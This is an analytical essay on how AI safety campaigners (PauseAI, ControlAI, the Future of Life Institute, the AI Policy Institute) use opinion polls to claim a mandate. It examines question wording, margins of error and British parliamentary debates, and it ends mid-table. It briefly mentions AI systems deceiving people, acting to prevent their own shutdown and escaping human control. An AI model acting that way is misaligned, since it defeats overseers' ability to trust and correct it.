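# How AI safety groups use opinion polls to claim a public mandate

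## The argument from polls to a mandate, and PauseAI's use of it

Several organisations that campaign for tighter control of artificial intelligence (AI) base part of their case on opinion polls. They argue that most people want the most advanced AI slowed, regulated or banned, that politicians have fallen behind, and that support on this scale gives politicians a mandate, meaning that it authorises or even obliges them to act. A governing party claims a mandate because people voted for it when they could read its manifesto, whereas a mandate from polls rests on the answers of a few thousand people, often to questions that the campaigners helped to write.

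PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) all argue this way, though they ask governments for somewhat different things. PauseAI, a network of volunteers with a non-profit organisation at its centre, wants governments to pause the development of superhuman AI. PauseAI (2026) says it is active in more than 14 countries, and its British branch calls for a global pause on frontier research (work on the most capable systems) until people know how to build powerful AI safely.

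ControlAI, a campaign group in London, lobbies the British Parliament for binding rules on the most powerful AI and for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks. FLI, an American non-profit, became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest systems for six months. Its later statement, covered in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". FLI therefore treats public support as a condition for lifting the ban as well as an argument for imposing it.

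### How a commissioned poll works

A commissioned poll is a survey that an organisation pays a polling firm to run. The sponsor picks the subject, usually has a say in the questions, and decides afterwards which results go at the top of the press release. The firm finds the respondents, mostly from an online panel, which is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. These people are not a random sample of the population, so the firm weights their answers. If men under 30 are 10% of the population but 5% of the sample, each of their answers counts double.

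Some sponsors run their own polls instead of leaving the work to a polling firm. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that wants more cautious AI development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters over two days in June 2026, using panels supplied by Cint Exchange. For its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI weighted the answers by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who had failed questions that checked whether they were paying attention.

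Pollsters usually report a margin of error, which is how far a result is likely to be from the true figure because of who happened to be sampled. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual (95%) margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.98/√*n*. Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, for which the formula gives a maximum margin of 0.98/√2,000, or about 2.2 percentage points, the same margin FLI reports.

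The same calculation for AIPI's 1,007 voters gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, but AIPI reports 4.2, probably because it weighted the responses. Counting some answers more than others makes the result less precise. A 4.2-point margin is what a random sample of about 540 people would give, since (0.98/0.042)² ≈ 540. Even that figure is generous, because the formula assumes random sampling and people choose whether to join an online panel.

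None of this arithmetic accounts for how the questions are worded. In AIPI's June survey, voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, by 57% to 21%. When AIPI offered the same people a choice between the same ban and data centres with safety rules and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38%, and the ban lost. That 19-point drop is far larger than the survey's margin of error of 4.2 points. Researchers call a change in answers caused by the way a question is put a wording effect, and it can easily be much larger than sampling error.

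### Five steps from a percentage to a mandate

PauseAI's *What are your concerns about AI development?*, a form for collecting the public's views, states the aim openly: the group builds public understanding and political pressure so that decision-makers "have the mandate" to adopt strong governance and eventually an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. Campaigners seldom spell out how a poll result gets them there. The argument needs five claims:

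1. A majority holds the view.
2. The question people answered matches the policy that the campaigners propose.
3. The view is informed and stable, so that it would survive a change of wording or a month of public debate.
4. The issue matters to people when they vote.
5. Politicians have not acted on it.

A large majority in a decently run poll establishes only the argument's first claim. Campaigners most easily overreach when they treat support for a poll question as support for a particular policy, because a general wish for caution is compatible with many different laws.

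The stability of public opinion is hard to establish on a subject that most people rarely think about. AI Impacts, a research project that tracks expectations about AI, lists two contrasting results in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until early 2024). In a 2017 survey, half of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. A year later, respondents to another survey ranked AI near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks. The more obvious explanation is that people easily agree with an alarming statement when they are given no alternatives, though public opinion may also have changed between the surveys. The general tendency to agree with whatever is proposed is called acquiescence. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review by a research centre on AI governance, found real public support for governing AI, but also found that results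 vary between surveys and that many people have mixed feelings about the technology.

An issue's salience is how much it matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. Campaigners could drop the claim about voting and still argue that representatives should do what most people want. But they could no longer threaten politicians, who lose no votes by ignoring a majority that votes on other issues.

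### PauseAI's polls page

PauseAI is the simplest case, because it collects other people's polls and does not appear to have commissioned any of its own. The January 2026 version of its website's "polls and surveys" page lists surveys of AI researchers, then of public opinion on catastrophic risk, then of public opinion on regulation. The sources range from academic-style research groups to fellow campaigners, including FLI.

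Collecting polls has an advantage over paying for one because PauseAI did not write the questions, and a single slanted question cannot explain similar answers from several organisations in several countries. But readers cannot easily see who did write the questions. PauseAI credits YouGov, a commercial polling firm, with the finding that 72% of Americans want AI to slow down and 8% want it to speed up. YouGov did the fieldwork, but *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), shows that AIPI commissioned the poll. The next entry is also credited only to YouGov, but its figures, such as the 73% who would hold AI companies liable for harms, come from AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. Two entries that look like a neutral pollster's work therefore come from the same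 advocacy group as a third, which is listed under AIPI's own name.

Copying figures also passes on mistakes. AIPI's press release pairs 72% with 8%, but in AI Impacts' list the two numbers belong to different questions. Voters preferred slowing down "development and deployment" to speeding it up by 72% to 12%. After reading brief arguments, they preferred going "slowly and deliberately" to speeding up by 82% to 8%. The release also gives two figures, 83% and 86%, for the share who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and PauseAI repeats the lower one. The breakdown at AI Impacts adds up to 86%, including 33 points from people who thought it only "somewhat" likely. These small errors do not change the overall picture, but they suggest that nobody who repeated the figures checked them against the questions.

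The evidence is mixed on whether PauseAI picked the flattering results. A 2024 copy of its page *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* included a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 50% backed a pause and 25% opposed it. The page no longer includes that survey, which is odd because PauseAI campaigns for a pause. It also no longer includes a survey of AI engineers and startup founders that suited PauseAI very well, in which over 60% put the chance of an AI catastrophe above one in four. The page still presents together two results that a more ruthless campaigner would have separated.

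### What 70% and 49% supported

In AIPI polling, 70% of Americans supported "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" and 14% opposed it. Fewer supported an international treaty to ban any "smarter-than-human" AI, with 49% in favour and 20% against.

Support drops by 21 points between the two questions, several times any plausible margin of error. Opposition rises by only 6 points, while the share who gave neither answer rises by 15, from 16% to 31%. It looks as though many people who like the aim are unsure about a treaty rather than opposed to it. The wording gives them reason to hesitate. "Preventing AI from quickly reaching" superhuman level mentions no law or drawback, and someone who merely wants AI to arrive more slowly can agree with it. The treaty question names a mechanism, covers "any" such AI and sets no end date.

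PauseAI demands an international agreement to halt dangerous development until safety and governance are in place. That is much closer to the treaty than to the general aim, although a conditional halt is milder than an outright ban. The relevant figure for PauseAI's policy is therefore nearer 49% than 70%. A supporter can fairly reply that 49% to 20% is still a lead of more than two to one, which most governments would be delighted to have. But it is only a plurality, and a campaign against the treaty would try to win over the nearly one-third of the public who are undecided.

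In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 people, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The same respondents were also asked about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is close to what PauseAI wants. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute interprets the support for a ban as mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. Its director, Daniel Colson, said much the same two years earlier, when he told TIME that voters do not see stopping AI development as an option and want "some third way" with guardrails. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a September 2026 poll, also found that Americans favour slowing development but not stopping it.

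PauseAI has a good reply. The standards that voters preferred to the ban included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control. If nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails for superhuman systems, as PauseAI believes, then enforcing the standards would amount to a pause. But AIPI did not ask voters whether they accept that technical premise, and they chose rules under which development continues.

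### The AI Policy Institute

Much of this polling leads back to AIPI because the institute was set up to produce such polls. Colson, a technology entrepreneur, launched it in August 2023 with a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters. In the launch release, AIPI already made nearly all of the mandate argument, arguing that the poll showed policymakers had to legislate if they did not want to be "out of touch with Americans". It also openly said it aimed to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AI Impacts calls it a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

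The 2023 questions went well beyond general worry to specific proposals that a legislator could draft, which makes the results easier to match to policy. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* reported 64% support, with 13% opposed, for a package of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced AI models. Some 65% would make developers demonstrate that such models are safe before release, with 11% opposed, and about half backed a legally mandated pause on AI research. However, voters read brief arguments before answering the licensing and proof-of-safety questions, so those results describe people whom AIPI had just briefed.

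AIPI also overstates some poll results in its summaries. It announced that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. According to AI Impacts, respondents were asked how concerned they were about such a threat, and 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. Pollsters commonly combine such answers, but being "somewhat concerned" about a threat is weak evidence of believing it could happen.

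By that autumn AIPI had begun to run surveys itself, without an outside polling firm as a check on the questions. For AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*, it questioned 1,132 registered voters about President Biden's executive order on AI through the survey platform Lucid. The polls also support direct lobbying. According to AI Policy Institute, Colson also runs the AI Policy Network, a lobbying non-profit. In January 2026 the institute polled 2,830 likely voters in contested congressional districts, and the network's head of government affairs concluded in AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) that "that's why we need AI legislation now".

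It is harder to say whether any of this influences legislators. Slingshot's *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*, the consultancy's account of its work for AIPI, claims that press coverage of the polls gave policymakers a "permission structure" to push for regulation, but Slingshot has a commercial interest in saying so. AIPI conceded in its launch release that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics". The same sentence appears in its *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, directly below a poll meant to show that the issue could win votes.

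### Polls in Parliament: the debate of 10 December 2025

A debate on AI safety in the British Parliament suggests that little of this polling reaches the politicians it is meant for. It took place in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on them. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened it, thanked two members of PauseAI, Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock, for helping him prepare, and urged every MP to read the briefing PauseAI had sent them. According to the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2025), he said that Britain had "the democratic mandate to lead in safe and trustworthy AI" and called for an AI Bill. He cited no polls, relying instead on warnings from prominent scientists and examples of AI systems deceiving people.

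Two other MPs did use figures. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, spoke of "public demand for regulation" and cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that 72% of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. Neither institute campaigns for a pause. Shockat Adam, an independent, said that four in five Americans had supported a Californian safety bill that lobbying then killed. He named no source, and American opinion cannot give the British government a mandate. Neither figure concerned a pause or a ban. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru did call for a global prohibition on superintelligence until it can be understood and controlled, but he relied on the authority of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

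The most awkward mandate for the government that afternoon came from Labour's own election manifesto. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, pointed out that Labour had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI models, and complained that ministers had kept putting it off. His own party was wary of following the European Union's approach to regulation, so he was criticising the delay more than asking for the law.

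Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, did not address the polls or the manifesto. He argued for regulating most AI in the settings where people use it, which existing laws on data protection, equality and competition already cover. He also praised the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, for examining more than 30 of them. On a new AI law, he said the government does not speculate on legislation, and he promised only to keep Parliament updated on the timing of any consultation.

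## ControlAI's YouGov polls and its campaign in the British Parliament

Unlike PauseAI, which collects other people's polls, ControlAI commissions its own. YouGov surveyed the British public for it in October 2023 and January 2025, and ControlAI released the results each time just before an international summit on AI. It has since drafted a bill to ban superintelligence and found an MP to introduce it, so its poll questions can be compared with the law it wants Parliament to pass.

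### The poll of October 2023

YouGov did the fieldwork on 18 and 19 October 2023. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) came out on 25 October, a week before the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the poll, 74% of voters agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, and 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. 57% favoured slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, while 24% opposed it. ControlAI concluded that regulation had a "broad, demographically and politically diverse mandate".

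"Politically diverse" is fair. Support for preventing the rapid arrival of superhuman AI was above 70% among Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters, and among both Leave and Remain voters in the 2016 EU referendum. Support for the treaty was higher among Leave voters (69%) than among Remain voters (60%). But ControlAI's announcement has no figures by age, sex or region to justify "demographically". With 60% of the whole sample backing the treaty, support must have been below 60% among people who voted on neither side, a group that includes everyone who was too young to vote in 2016.

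ControlAI paraphrases the questions in its announcement and gives the exact wording in a linked file of results. The treaty result matters most to the campaign, but the announcement does not include the share of respondents who were opposed. It includes enough on six other measures to show how opinion divided. The last column of the table shows the "don't know" share for training runs and model creation, where ControlAI reports one, and the remaining percentage for the other measures.

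| Measure (October 2023) | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning deepfakes | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| A global watchdog for AI | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Making companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Regulating the creation of AI models | 71% | 9% | 20% |
| Limits on AI models that people do not yet understand | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| Slowing the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% | 19% |

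Opposition reaches 24% on slowing AI down but never exceeds 11% on any other measure. Most of the other measures put the burden on AI companies, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing to them. A slowdown would obviously delay the benefits of AI too, so that question is probably the first place to look for evidence of how ControlAI's majorities would hold up once ministers started talking about jobs and new medicines.

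### The poll of January 2025

YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. A random sample of that size would have a maximum margin of error of 2 points, but YouGov drew its respondents, as usual, from a panel of volunteers. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a survey from two months earlier, used a panel recruited at random.

This time ControlAI tested much of its own programme. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 82% wanted the government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) to test advanced models, 76% wanted monitoring of large clusters of computers, 74% supported making the institute a regulator, and 71% supported a licensing regime. The most popular measure, at 87%, was a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Support was generally lower for prohibiting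 AI that could break out of its environment (75%), improve itself (63%) or become smarter than humans (60%). Only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

ControlAI calls these results a "public mandate" for targeted regulation of the most capable systems. It summarises them loosely, writing that the public favours halting the quick development of superintelligence (73%), "particularly through" giving the institute regulatory powers (74%). These appear to be two separate results, and the published figures don't show that respondents saw the institute as the way to stop superintelligence. They may just have liked the idea of a regulator.

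### Why "quickly" is more popular than a ban

In both polls, more people supported preventing superhuman AI from arriving quickly (74% in 2023 and 73% in 2025) than supported banning it (60% in both years). As with the AI Policy Institute's similar American questions, people who only want superhuman AI to come later can support the first aim without the second. ControlAI therefore cannot count the full 73% as supporters of a ban, though it can fairly say that a majority in Britain supports one.

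Surprisingly, the treaty ban had slightly more support in 2023 than slowing AI down, by 60% to 57%. If people had been judging the policies by how strict they were, the ban should have had much less support. They may have thought the slowdown applied to the AI they already used, and the ban to a dangerous machine that nobody had built. That would suit ControlAI, which wants to stop superintelligence and leave specialised AI alone. But it would also mean that many supporters had never had to think about where to draw the line between the two, and they might change their minds if a ban covered a product they liked.

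Over 15 months in which millions of people tried AI for themselves, support for preventing a rapid arrival moved by one point and support for a ban did not change, even though the 2023 result was for a treaty and the 2025 result for a law. This is decent evidence that the view is stable. It does not show that people would keep the view after hearing arguments about its drawbacks, since neither of ControlAI's summaries reports a question that raised any.

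### Would people have agreed to anything?

Every measure in ControlAI's two summaries won a majority. ControlAI sees this as a sign of consensus, but acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever a survey proposes, would produce the same result. In its defence, ControlAI noted in 2023 that people could have answered "don't know". Only 18% did so on registering large training runs and 20% on regulating the creation of models, and ControlAI stressed that the great majority supported these rules despite their technical nature.

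The "don't know" option is a weaker defence than it looks, because people who say yes when unsure are the ones who pass over it. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and it is hard to believe that more than 80% of British voters knew this in October 2023. Most of them were probably answering an easier question, such as whether AI companies should have to tell the authorities what they are doing. Their answers express a real preference that a government could act on, but not an informed opinion about training runs.

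Still, acquiescence cannot explain everything. People who agreed with whatever they heard would have backed every measure about equally, but support ranged from 57% to 86% in the first poll and from 60% to 87% in the second. Respondents were also willing to be negative about technology executives. In YouGov's own December 2023 survey, which did not ask people to agree to a proposal, 60% said they were not comfortable with AI more intelligent than the average human, against 26% who were, so the unease is real and does not depend on who pays for the poll. However, ControlAI's ban also got 60%, and one would expect fewer people to want a ban than to feel uncomfortable, so acquiescence may have raised support for it. If it added ten points, the ban would not have a majority without them, though a measure with 87% support still would.

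A standard remedy is to offer respondents two alternatives instead of one proposal. ControlAI says it did something like this in 2025, and that respondents "consistently and decisively" preferred stronger oversight. But it describes the alternatives as "the current unregulated approach" and a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If YouGov's wording was similar, the result is close to worthless, because hardly anyone would reject an option described as preventing danger. A fairer poll would offer a choice between the ban and mandatory safety standards, as the AI Policy Institute's did in June 2026.

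### The TIME exclusive and Labour's promise

ControlAI gave the 2025 results exclusively to TIME, which published *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* on 6 February, a few days before political leaders and technology executives met in Paris to discuss AI. Alongside the poll, 16 lawmakers from the two main parties issued a statement calling on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

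Labour had repeatedly delayed its AI bill, while Prime Minister Keir Starmer spoke in January 2025 of AI being "mainlined into the veins" of the nation. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told TIME that ministers seemed to be "sidelining their promises" for "the shiny attraction of growth", and that the public wanted the promises kept.

This argument is much stronger than one from polls alone. Labour had won an election on a manifesto that contained the promise, so the usual objection to a mandate from polls, that nobody voted for it, does not apply. The poll also suggested that voters still liked the idea. It matches Labour's promise especially closely on the AI Safety Institute, since TIME describes the 74% as support for Labour's own pledge to put the institute into law with the powers of a regulator.

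The argument supports regulation but not a ban on superintelligence, which Labour never promised. Miotti asked for "narrow, targeted, surgical" rules, and the "mandate" ControlAI claimed in 2023 and 2025 was for regulation. The campaign has only the 60% figure to support a mandate for prohibition. Miotti's case also depends on his view that narrow rules would not hurt growth, so a minister who disagreed could accept every figure in the poll and still delay the bill.

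### The Lords debate of 29 January 2026

The number of lawmakers supporting the campaign grew from 16 in February 2025 to more than 100 by January 2026 and more than 125 by the middle of that year. That is fewer than one in ten members of Parliament, which has 650 MPs and more than 700 peers, but it is a lot for a small group to recruit in about 18 months. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI attributes the support "in part" to thousands of messages from the public. It also says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, as well as the British prime minister's office.

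People who write to their MP care about the subject, but they have selected themselves and often use a campaign's web form, so their letters are weak evidence of what most voters think. A poll is better evidence of that, but it doesn't show whether any of those voters will remember the issue on election day. A campaigner has a stronger case with both than with only one, so one might expect ControlAI's allies to cite the polls whenever they spoke.

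The House of Lords discussed superintelligence twice in January 2026. On 8 January, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans ministers had for "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He and another speaker thanked ControlAI for its support.

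In the transcript of the second debate at Westminster Brief, nobody cites a poll of the public, and the only survey mentioned is of AI researchers. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who backs the campaign, listed ControlAI's proposals: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment, and licensing. ControlAI had a poll majority for each proposal, but he mentioned none of these results. He and the other speakers quoted Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of AI companies instead.

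Polls may have been of little use to peers arguing for a moratorium. Peers do not face voters, so public demand is an awkward argument for them to make, and the sceptics in the debate did not dispute what the public wanted. They doubted that a moratorium could work, which polls of public support cannot settle. One said it would be desirable but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House, and Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. The last speaker before the minister feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea develop the technology first.

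The minister gave much the same answer as Kanishka Narayan had given MPs in December. Public opinion came up only as a condition for selling the technology. Lord Clement-Jones warned that adoption would stall without public confidence, and the minister agreed that trust was vital.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to make a short speech in favour of a new law. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom and create powers to monitor and control such work. Bills of this kind hardly ever pass without government backing. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a note by the law firm Pinsent Masons, attributes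 this to a shortage of parliamentary time, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness.

The bill is close to what ControlAI polled. It is milder in that it targets superintelligence, which would have to be far better than anyone, while the poll asked about systems "smarter than human", which could mean beating an average person at most tasks. People who would ban smarter-than-human systems should have no trouble banning superintelligence. The bill's monitoring powers also resemble the monitoring of large computer clusters, which 76% supported in the poll. But the bill goes further by having Britain act alone, which is what worried the sceptics in the Lords. The 2023 question was about a treaty that would bind other countries too, and ControlAI reports no question in either poll about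 Britain acting alone.

Sobel's arguments have been mainly about duty and security. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, Sobel (2025) told Labour members that regulation was owed to voters, including those "to come", who cannot answer polls. In PoliticsHome, he called superintelligence a national security threat and counted parliamentarians as his coalition. TIME's coverage also changed. Perrigo's 2025 exclusive had a headline about what the public wanted. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked the British bill to a similar one in the United States and attributed the push to growing fears of AI escaping human control.

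Three days after the bill's introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter, published by ControlAI, asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Like the public in ControlAI's polls, its supporters in Parliament seem readier to back regulation than a ban. More than 125 endorse binding regulation, and a little over half that number signed the letter supporting a ban. The comparison is rough, because ControlAI had far longer to collect the 125 endorsements.

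### The government's answer

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but it did not rule out other action. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of the Guardian's report, says ministers were exploring future interventions. A month later they had apparently not settled on any. Breese (2026) writes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

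Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. MPs seem never to have debated it. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate planned for six days later, on 19 November, as the first in the Commons chamber on the subject. That would be normal for such a bill, because a single MP can block a bill that the House has not had time to debate. The 19 November debate may not have been the first, though, since *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced one for the evening of 26 October. Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who had called for a global prohibition in December 2025, told Davies about AI systems hacking companies and breaching government systems, and about a former Anthropic engineer's warning that superintelligence could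 threaten human existence within the decade.

On 30 November Burnham gave the campaign part of what it wanted. In a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact meets the letter's request for international leadership but is not a ban. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the law that Labour promised in 2024 is delayed again.

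The timing suggests that the polls did not cause the change of tone. The British majorities recorded in October 2023 had barely changed by January 2025, when Starmer was steering away from regulation. By late 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, AI agents had broken into real systems, and ControlAI had spent two years briefing politicians. Public opinion may also have shifted, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests. Any of these is a more likely cause than the two polls, which the campaign's own allies seldom mentioned in Parliament.

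## The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey and its superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute gave its own poll a much larger role in the United States than ControlAI's allies gave theirs in Parliament. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, proposes a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only with scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

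Three days before launching the statement, FLI published a survey run by the American consultancy Bryson Gillette. The consultancy sorted people into those who were "bought in" to developing advanced AI under current conditions, those who were not, and an "ambiguous" group in between. So when it launched the statement, FLI already had evidence that the public did not consent.

### What people read and what they answered

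Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through an online panel. The firm says it selected all of them at random, presumably from its lists of phone numbers and panel members.

Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" AI pursues complex goals on its own and matches skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman" AI far exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks, which is close to the definition of superintelligence in FLI's statement. Both descriptions ended with a note that people disagree about building such systems. In the note on superhuman AI, supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks".

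That is about as balanced as one can expect from a sponsor that wants a ban. Respondents also read a more questionable sentence, which said that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Many researchers do think so, but respondents saw no opposing view. The sentence doesn't seem to have persuaded them, since few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

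In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% said that developers should wait for confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Together they make up the 64% who were "not bought in". For expert-level AI, the total was 57%, including the 17% who said "never". When asked about approaches to developing advanced AI, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it, while 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Only 5% wanted either kind of AI "as quickly as possible".

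The survey's finding that 64% did not support superhuman AI is better evidence than most campaigners have. Respondents chose one answer from options ranging from "never" to "as quickly as possible", so a tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes can't explain the result. The figure is also close to the 60% who backed a ban in ControlAI's British polls. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a later survey in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

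The answers still don't quite match the statement. People who said "never" want something stricter than FLI does. The other 34% accept a safety condition, but the answer they chose does not include public buy-in or a law that would stop companies in the meantime. FLI's own conclusion from the survey was also milder than the prohibition it asked for three days later. It found "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to advance cautiously, educate people broadly and involve trusted scientific institutions.

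### How 16% became 5%

FLI was much less careful in its press release for the statement. The headline of *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) continues "as Poll Shows Americans Don't Want It". FLI's website dates the release 27 March 2026, but it is from October 2025. Fortune quoted it on 22 October of that year in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs* (Nolan, 2025).

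According to the release, only 5% of Americans "support the current status quo of unregulated development". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, inverted the figure and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% are the people who chose "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette, the pollster, counted 16% as supporting the development of superhuman AI under current conditions, because it also included people who would leave development to normal business processes. By the pollster's definition, the status quo had about three times as much support as FLI said.

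The survey's other figures also contradict the claim about unregulated development. Among people who did badly on a test about what AI can do, 39% supported "unrestricted development". This group was 15% of the sample, so the supporters within it alone amount to nearly 6% of all adults.

Tegmark's 95% is defensible if "race" means developing superintelligence as fast as possible. But it includes the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes, the 16% whom Bryson Gillette called ambiguous, and a few per cent who fitted no group. FLI had little need to exaggerate, because its position already led by 64% to 16%.

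Reporters mostly repeated the figures they received. Nolan gave the 5%, 64% and 73% figures along with Tegmark's 95%. Combs (2025), in *Prince Harry, Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon sign petition to prohibit AI*, took the 5% and 73% from Tegmark's launch video. Transformer did better, splitting the 64% into its two parts and disclosing that FLI funds its publisher, but it also wrote that just 5% favoured unregulated development. None of the three mentioned the 16%.

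In this coverage, the list of signatories, from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, showed that the cause had supporters on the left and the right, and the poll suggested that they spoke for ordinary people. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, went further. He said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether their work was OK but that FLI had, referring to its poll of 2,000 Americans.

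### Regulated like medicines, and like software

The 73% for slow, heavily regulated development has a different weakness, because respondents rated each approach separately and could support as many as they liked. About as many people supported regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. The third most popular approach was regulation "like software", and companies generally release software without seeking approval.

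In Bryson Gillette's ranking, software-style regulation finished ahead of the immediate pause, which 64% supported. At least 28% of Americans (64 + 64 − 100) therefore supported both pausing advanced AI immediately and regulating it like software. The two can be reconciled, for instance if the pause comes first and the light rules follow, but it seems unlikely that many respondents had such a plan in mind.

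People in the industry also gave inconsistent answers. Among those who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some must have supported both. Among people who use AI every day, 39% supported unrestricted development, but the three most popular approaches all involved regulation.

Regulation of some kind ranked first in every group that Bryson Gillette reports, which suggests that the wish for it is real. But a minister could cite the same table as FLI to claim a mandate for either software-style rules or a licensing system modelled on medicines.

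### Does knowing more make people more cautious?

Bryson Gillette tested its respondents' knowledge of AI, which gives FLI an unusually direct answer to the common objection that the public knows too little about AI for its opinion to count. It asked them when AI would be able to do various things, with answers from "already can" to "never", and gave each person a score out of 16. Most knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't experience genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

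| | Low score (0–7) | Moderate score (8–11) | High score (12–16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 15% | 61% | 24% |
| Not bought in to superhuman AI | 49% | 64% | 72% |
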